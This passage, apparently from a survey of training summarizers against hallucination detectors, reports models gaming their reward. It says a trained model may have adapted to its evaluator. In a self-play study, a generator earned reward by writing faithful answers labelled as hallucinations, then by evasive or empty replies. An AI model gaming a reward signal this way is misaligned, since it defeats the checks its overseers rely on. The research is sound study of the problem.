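| HARPO (4B) | Its reward model | Hallucinated: 7.3%, 1.1% | None for hallucination |
| TIAO | UniEval | Consistency: 0.820, 0.946 | None |

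Human raters confirmed an improvement in all three studies that used them. In Roit and colleagues' study, the gain was 29 points by human ratings and 31 by the classifier. Outside automatic measures also showed improvement, but sometimes much less. In one case, the improvement was 6 points on FactScore and 28 on the detector. Seethakantha and colleagues trained a model on MedCat's labels and had clinicians, rather than an automatic measure, count the hallucinations in its summaries.

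The evidence for BALTO's very low hallucination rates is weaker. RAGTruth's human labels cover only the six original models' responses, so BALTO's evaluator had to score the new ones. The outside judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, chose which response people would prefer rather than which was more faithful. The evaluator rated the trained 8B model more faithful on RAGTruth than Claude Opus 4.8 (98.4% compared with 96.3%). Training may have made the small model unusually faithful on this task, or the model may have adapted to the evaluator.

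The evaluator's false-alarm rate is one reason to suspect that the model learned to avoid supported statements that this evaluator tends to reject. If the evaluator wrongly rejects 2.4% of supported claims, it should flag about a fifth of completely faithful responses with ten claims each, but it flagged only 1.6% of all responses after training. The 2.4% figure is a rough estimate.

### Training a generator to fool a detector

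*Hallucination Self-Play* shows what can happen when a model has a strong incentive to exploit a detector. Yang and colleagues started with two copies of one model. The generator writes false answers to questions about supplied documents, and the detector is trained to catch them. They train the two copies in turn so that the detector keeps getting harder examples.

The detector checks each answer ten times. If it catches the answer in a share *a* of those checks, the generator's reward is

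R = 1 − a if a > 0, and 0 if a = 0.

The generator earned the most reward for false answers that the detector caught only occasionally. But it learned to earn rewards more easily by writing faithful answers, which the detector rarely flagged. The program stored these answers as examples of hallucinations, and training on them would teach the detector to reject supported text.

To prevent this, Yang and colleagues rewarded a generated answer only if it omitted the known correct answer or contained a name that appeared in neither the question nor the document. The generator then began refusing to answer or writing vague replies, which omit the correct answer without stating anything false. They addressed this with a penalty of −1 for empty or evasive answers.

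They tried each version on 500 questions and checked ten of the resulting answers by hand:

| Safeguards | Really hallucinated | Average reward | Answers kept for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 0.288 | 91 |
| Tests, no penalty for evasion | 70% | 0.333 | 277 |
| Penalty for evasion, no tests | 0% | 1.000 | 500 |
| Neither | 0% | 1.000 | 500 |

Without the two tests, the generator earned a perfect average reward even though none of the ten checked answers was hallucinated. (The printed formula allows at most 0.9 with ten checks, so these runs presumably used a slightly different reward.) The benefit of the evasion penalty is less certain, because the difference between 90% and 70% is only two answers out of ten.

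Self-play improved the detector modestly. On RAGTruth's summaries, one round raised a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B detector's F1 for whole responses from 69.9% to 72.5%. In a separate test of a smaller model on 11 datasets, two rounds raised average F1 from 82.5% to 84.4%. When the generator stayed fixed, F1 rose to 83.3% after one round but fell to 73.6% after the second, so further training on the same kind of artificial error made the detector worse. The method cannot supply new span labels because the generator does not mark which words it made up.

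A summarizer is not told to deceive its detector, but reinforcement learning still reinforces whatever the detector scores highly. Vague replies resemble the omissions that faithfulness rewards can encourage in summaries. Both safeguards in self-play worked by checking something other than the detector's verdict. Summaries have no single correct answer, so a similar safeguard would need another outside check, such as a list of key facts the summary should include.
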